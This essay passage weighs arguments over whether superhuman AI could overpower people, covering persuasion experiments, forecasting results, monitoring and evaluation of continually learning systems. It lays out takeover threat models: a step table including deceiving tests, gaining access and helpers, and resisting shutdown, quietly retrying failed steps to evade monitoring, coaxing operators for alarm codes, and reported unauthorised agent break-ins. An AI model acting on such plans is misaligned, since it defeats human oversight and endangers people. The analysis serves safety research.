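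The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) gives a longer version of the argument in *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*. He says intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns. He argues that designers can't maximise every dimension at once, so a machine that does everything will do each thing worse than a specialist. Kelly also thinks that intelligence must have limits, as physical quantities do, and asks how we know that people haven't already reached them. He expects hundreds of new kinds of mind, many of them better than people in some ways but none better in every way.

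Both writers move from "AI can't be all-powerful" to "AI is unlikely to overpower us". That step needs the premise that only an all-powerful system could overpower people, which neither of them defends and which seems clearly false. Pinker mentions in passing that technologically advanced societies have enslaved or annihilated others. Those societies were far from omniscient, but they had an advantage in a few things that mattered, such as ships and weapons.

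The danger from an AI system therefore depends on which tasks it does better than people, by how much, and what people can do in response. A machine could be bad at finding acorns and still be far better than any person at breaking into computers. Kelly's world of many alien minds isn't obviously safe either, since he expects them to exceed us in many dimensions. He grants that the chance of a superhuman AI is greater than zero, but compares it to an asteroid strike, which he thinks deserves some preparation without dominating policy. CITP's *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence*, a reply on a Princeton technology-policy blog, finds his case unconvincing and calls it almost certain that machine intelligence will eventually surpass ours. Kelly also found no evidence that AI performance was doubling at regular intervals, but the time horizons METR measures have since doubled that way,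 at least on software tasks.

Pinker also makes an argument that doesn't depend on the limits of intelligence. He says that being smart is different from wanting something, and that people want to dominate because evolution made them competitive, so a designed machine needn't share that desire. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that intelligence automatically brings a desire to dominate. But people who worry about AI mostly agree that goals are separate from intelligence, and they conclude that a capable system won't have good goals unless someone succeeds in giving it some. Nor does a system have to be close to all-powerful to act against people's wishes. In 2026, AI agents at more than one company took actions that nobody had authorised, including break-ins at outside organisations.

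### Where there is room to do better than people

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares define superintelligence as a mind much more capable than any human at almost every kind of prediction and steering, where steering means choosing actions that bring about some result. The definition covers only problems where humans leave substantial room for improvement. Nobody can outplay a careful adult at tic-tac-toe, and no known method can reverse a secure hash, so a system could fail to do either and still be superintelligent.

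This definition makes headroom important. Headroom is the gap between the best human performance at a task and the best possible performance. If the tasks that give one side power over another have little headroom, a superintelligence might have a large advantage only at tasks like chess.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a similar argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they say risk depends on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as their distant ancestors but can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is another such tool, so the relevant comparison is between an AI system and people who are using AI.

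Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people would lose control of AI in two steps. AI systems would first gain power as they became more capable, then use that power against people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that those who fear superintelligence have given up on preventing the first step and rely on alignment, which means making powerful systems act as people intend. The two would instead try to prevent the first step by limiting what a system can access, monitoring it, and building in ways to shut it down.

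*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), a reply to the essay, objects that comparing AI with "people using AI" makes the claim true by definition, because every improvement in AI also improves the human team. In chess, for example, Garry Kasparov responded to his loss to Deep Blue by promoting mixed teams of humans and computers, which he said could beat the strongest computer playing alone. By about 2013, according to the reply, the human partner had become useless. A person who can only approve a machine's moves is still formally part of the team but has little control over the game.

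Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this happened in chess, and attribute it to computers' speed. They expect few real tasks to resemble chess. In many others, they think, people are already close to a limit set by "irreducible error", the part of the outcome that nobody could predict or control. A common measure of forecasting error, the Brier score, makes this idea exact. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a true probability p and the forecaster says f, the expected score is

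p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

If the true probability is 70% and a good human forecaster says 60%, the forecaster's expected score is 0.21 + 0.01, or 0.22. A perfect forecaster would say 70% and get 0.21, which is hardly any better.

But the limit depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose further research shows that half of these "70%" events really have a 90% chance and the other half have a 50% chance. Someone who can tell them apart gets an average score of 0.17, which was impossible before. So it is hard to know how much error is irreducible until someone does better. *AI is Not Normal Technology* gives the example of protein structure prediction, where accuracy had plateaued at about 40% before AlphaFold raised it to about 90%. That plateau was far from a natural limit, though the 40% figure came mostly from other computer programs, so it is a poor measure of what people can do unaided.

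Narayanan and Kapoor made their view testable by naming two tasks where they think people are near the limit of possible performance. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially teams using simple automated tools. They made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

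### Persuasion by text

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first, each participant rated a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, usually for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

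Some of the human persuaders were the best performers from a tournament with over a thousand entrants. Others were elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. Both groups competed for a top prize of £1,000 and earned more for each conversation if they came closer to the AI's results. In a second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after spending eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations.

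| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with control | Lead of the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament's best performers | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |
| AI held to human speed and length | About the same as coached debaters | 4.2 points |

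None of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Coaching may have helped the debaters a little, but the improvement was small enough to be due to chance.

The last row of the table suggests why the AI won. Debaters took about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost immediately. When the researchers made the AI write about as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Human slowness therefore seems to matter a great deal in text conversations, though Narayanan and Kapoor had written that it is irrelevant in most areas. The tie at equal speed is more favourable to them, because we would expect it if the best debaters had little room to improve their choice of words. The tie could also be a coincidence, since the researchers tested only one way of restricting the AI.

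These political conversations don't test the exact prediction, because agreeing with a policy requires no sacrifice. In the final experiment, which came closer, Hackenburg and colleagues found the AI more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children. But Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that such a test wouldn't count, since people often give to charity willingly. Their prediction about self-interest therefore hasn't failed, and it would be hard to test ethically.

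It may also be less reassuring than it sounds. A fraudster usually persuades people that an investment is safe or that he works for their bank, so that handing over the money seems sensible. An AI system trying to get an employee's password could do the same, so an advantage in changing beliefs might be enough.

The advantage is limited, however. More than half of the participants who had opposed a position still didn't support it after talking to the AI, though 48% did, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to the various groups of people. The study measured opinions immediately after one text conversation, so it doesn't show how persuasive the AI would be if people could think overnight or ask a friend.

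### Forecasting tournaments

AI forecasting improved faster than some had predicted. Between mid-2024 and mid-2025, professional forecasters beat AI systems in every quarterly comparison. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports AI scores of −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0, where zero is a tie, though the second gap could be due to chance. Metaculus (2026) reported in February that professionals were still ahead and projected that AI would pass them by mid-2027.

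In July, the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. ForecastBench is a continuously updated test. According to Epoch AI, some of its questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and a program generates the rest from databases, such as economic and financial ones. Because nobody knows the answers yet, developers can't have trained their models on them.

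On 5 September, for the first time, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting tournament with hundreds of entrants. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems also came second and fifth. These systems are usually ordinary language models that companies have adapted for forecasting. Some combine several companies' models, which research different parts of a question and then debate the answer.

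There are good reasons not to treat this as a decisive victory. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that ForecastBench compares improving AI systems with superforecasters' results from a single exercise in 2024. Good Judgment has an interest in the comparison because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the objection is fair. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes the tournament results as more like those of exhibition matches than of strict head-to-head contests.

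*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) provides the best evidence for limited headroom. On ForecastBench's market questions, forecasters see the current market price, which serves as a probability. By 11 August the benchmark had tested 527 human and AI forecasters. Of those with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than if they had copied the price. None reliably beat it after Dominus corrected for the number of tests, though an AI system and the median superforecaster came closest. With 527 tests and no correction, about 26 forecasters with no real skill could pass an ordinary 5% test by luck.

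So both the best people and the best machines may be near the limit on these questions, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. Some betting results suggest otherwise. Hindustan Times reports that one AI company had made 6% on $100,000 since June, and that a developer at another had turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months. The first gain could easily be luck, and the second is one of the best returns in the exchange's history, so it is weak evidence of what a typical system could earn. A small but real advantage can still earn a lot if a system can use it often. Someone who wins 55% of equal, even-money bets may well lose money over ten bets, but has only about a one in 1,000 chance of losing money over 1,000.

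The prediction about forecasting has therefore survived so far, though it looks much less safe than it did in 2025. AI has caught up with trained people but hasn't clearly passed them, and none of these contests tested it against a well-equipped human team. Speed can also be an advantage. *Tetlock Among the Machines* says that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take its author a week. The AI read election results in Amharic for one question and checked Vatican newsletters for another. The essay rates the AI's judgment below people's but argues that its speed and capacity make up for this. As with persuasion, AI's main advantage seems to be how much it can do, and measuring only the headroom in quality would miss that.

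Most of these questions are also about what will happen, while a planner needs to know what would happen if it took a particular action. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on questions with an "if" in them. It also reports experts' view that AI was probably still worse than top superforecasters at these questions, though they were waiting for better tests. For arguments about dangerous plans, this weakness matters more than a small difference in tournament scores.

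### Scenarios that credit a system with too much

People who warn about AI can make the opposite mistake, treating "much better than people" as though it meant "unlimited". For example, they may assume that a system can infer anything from very little data, but even a perfect reasoner can't choose between theories that predict the same observations.

Some arguments about risk also assume that experiments take no time. Kelly calls this "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds progress back, and objects to it for much the same reasons as Amodei. Pinker quotes an example from the computer scientist Ramez Naam, who imagines an AI that instantly designs a better chip and then has to wait for a factory, which needs energy, materials from around the world and specialised equipment.

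These are strong objections to a scenario in which an AI cures ageing or invents a new physics over a weekend. They are weaker against a scenario in which an AI breaks into a computer network, because a failed attempt takes seconds and costs almost nothing. How exaggerated a scenario is therefore depends on the domain. Fraud might require only e-mails, whereas a biological weapon might require months of laboratory work.

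People can also assume that every step in a scenario will succeed. Suppose a plan has eight independent steps, each with a 95% chance of working, and any failure alerts people who then shut the system down. The plan succeeds about 66% of the time, which is far from certain but still much too often to be safe. If the system could quietly retry each failed step once, the plan's chance of success would rise to about 98%. Better monitoring can therefore make a real difference even against a very capable system, because it reduces the number of chances to retry unnoticed.

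The same applies to deception. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a view in which a superintelligent system would easily defeat any attempt to find out whether it was aligned. This view assumes too much about the system. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that researchers can examine a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to help, and they call deception "a mere engineering problem". They are probably too confident in the engineers, and they acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deceptive behaviour.

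### What each step of the argument requires

Yudkowsky's example of a late-night phone call helps show which abilities a dangerous plan needs. A general AI trying to win a Go match could learn that people play worse when tired, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can place calls. It could then call its opponent late at night to disturb their sleep, which AlphaGo could not have done. Each fact comes from a different domain, and knowing about phones would not help a system that knew nothing about sleep.

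No step in this plan requires superhuman skill, and a mischievous child could carry it out. The system only has to learn several ordinary things and combine them. Ten domains give 120 possible sets of three, so testing each domain separately would miss most combinations. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about misuse. A criminal can ask a model to summarise public profiles and write a convincing e-mail. Both tasks are innocent, and the harm comes from how the criminal combines the results. Drexler's separate services would make such combinations harder for an AI, though a service that coordinated the others could bring the problem back.

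A typical argument for catastrophe has several steps, which need different abilities.

| Step | What it needs | What it doesn't need |
|---|---|---|
| The system pursues something its developers didn't intend | Enough competence to pursue a goal | Superhuman skill |
| Tests miss the problem | Deception, or learning that happens after the tests | Perfect deception |
| The system gains access, money or helpers | An advantage over people in computer security or persuasion | An advantage in every field |
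| It combines these into a plan | Learning across several domains and predicting the effects of its actions | Predicting everything |
| People can't stop it | More power than people who have AI tools of their own | Unlimited power |
| People have too little time to respond | Fast learning in tasks with fast feedback | Instant experiments |

No row requires a universal solver or an omniscient reasoner, but some steps are better supported than others. The persuasion experiments are evidence about gaining helpers, and the forecasting results are weaker evidence about planning. Neither shows that a system could keep control of anything once people had noticed and started to resist. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and power seems most useful for that step, because a system that outwits a few employees doesn't yet control the electricity supply. *AI is Not Normal Technology*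 replies that intelligence has always helped people gain power, and that an AI could hire people and other AI systems to do what it can't. That makes the step possible, but its likelihood depends on how well the people and AI tools opposing the system work.

A malicious person can also supply the goal and the plan that a narrow system lacks. A system with one dangerous skill may then be enough to cause harm, whether or not it counts as AGI.

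### When the system keeps learning

Pinker is reassured that people test machines before using them. Narayanan and Kapoor add that organisations give a system important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. For example, a robot that broke traffic laws to fetch paperclips faster would never be put in charge of a factory. This is a reasonable account of trust in a system that stays the same, but if the system keeps learning, the version making important decisions may differ from the one that earned the trust.

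A test before release measures the skills a system has that day. Suppose its developers require extra precautions for a score above 50 on some dangerous skill. The system scores 20 at release, then gains five points a week from its work, so it reaches 50 after six weeks. If the developers test it every 13 weeks, it can spend seven weeks above the threshold before anyone finds out. Testing after a fixed amount of learning would be safer than testing on fixed dates, since a busy copy may change more in a week than an idle one does in a year.

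Copies of a model that do different jobs will learn different things, so developers can't learn much about the others by testing one. A model that pools what the copies learn could also acquire a combination of skills no single copy had. Freezing the parameters would help but wouldn't stop all learning, since a model can still save notes and read them later. Developers would need to keep earlier versions, record what each copy had learned and be able to remove it.

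Evaluators could also test how fast a system learns, for example by giving it a textbook and a week of practice in a harmless subject that resembles a dangerous one, then measuring how much it improved. On an ordinary test of dangerous knowledge, two systems that both scored 10 would look equally safe, even if one would need a year of specialised training to reach 50 and the other only an afternoon of reading.

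Current safety thresholds mostly cover skills in separate domains, and companies disagree about which domains to include. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework originally covered persuasion, but a revision in April 2025 removed it and kept biological and chemical threats, computer security and AI self-improvement. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework. Given the 2026 persuasion results, including persuasion seems wiser. Domain thresholds suit a machine with a fixed set of skills, because testers can check each skill separately. For a learner, the threshold for self-improvement is probably the most informative, since that ability can lead to many others.

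Developers may also try to make a system safe by keeping dangerous knowledge out of its training. This works only if the system can't learn the missing knowledge later or work it out. Suppose the owner of a filter plant doesn't want its controller to know how to switch off a safety alarm. If the controller understands electrical engineering and has the wiring diagrams, it can probably deduce the method. But if the method requires a random 12-digit code, the controller can't deduce the code and would have to find it written down or persuade an operator to reveal it.

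Withholding knowledge from a system can still be worthwhile, because the system needs time and effort to learn it, and the owner may notice the attempt, for example when a controller starts asking operators for alarm codes. But this protection weakens as the system gets better at learning, and it is weakest for knowledge that follows from common facts or is easy to find online. Limiting what the controller can physically do doesn't have this weakness, because knowing how the alarm works is much less useful to a controller that has no connection to it.

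One safety advantage of learning after release is that the system may be weak at first. In his interview with Patel, Ilya Sutskever said he had come to place more importance on releasing AI gradually and early, because even most people who work on AI can't imagine a much more powerful system until they see one. Patel argued that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mainly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and he saw no reason for AI to be different. His argument is persuasive for failures that people can see and survive. Gradual release offers less protection against a system that behaves well while it is weak and changes as it learns, so the people who release it would have to keep checking it long after it began to seem reliable.
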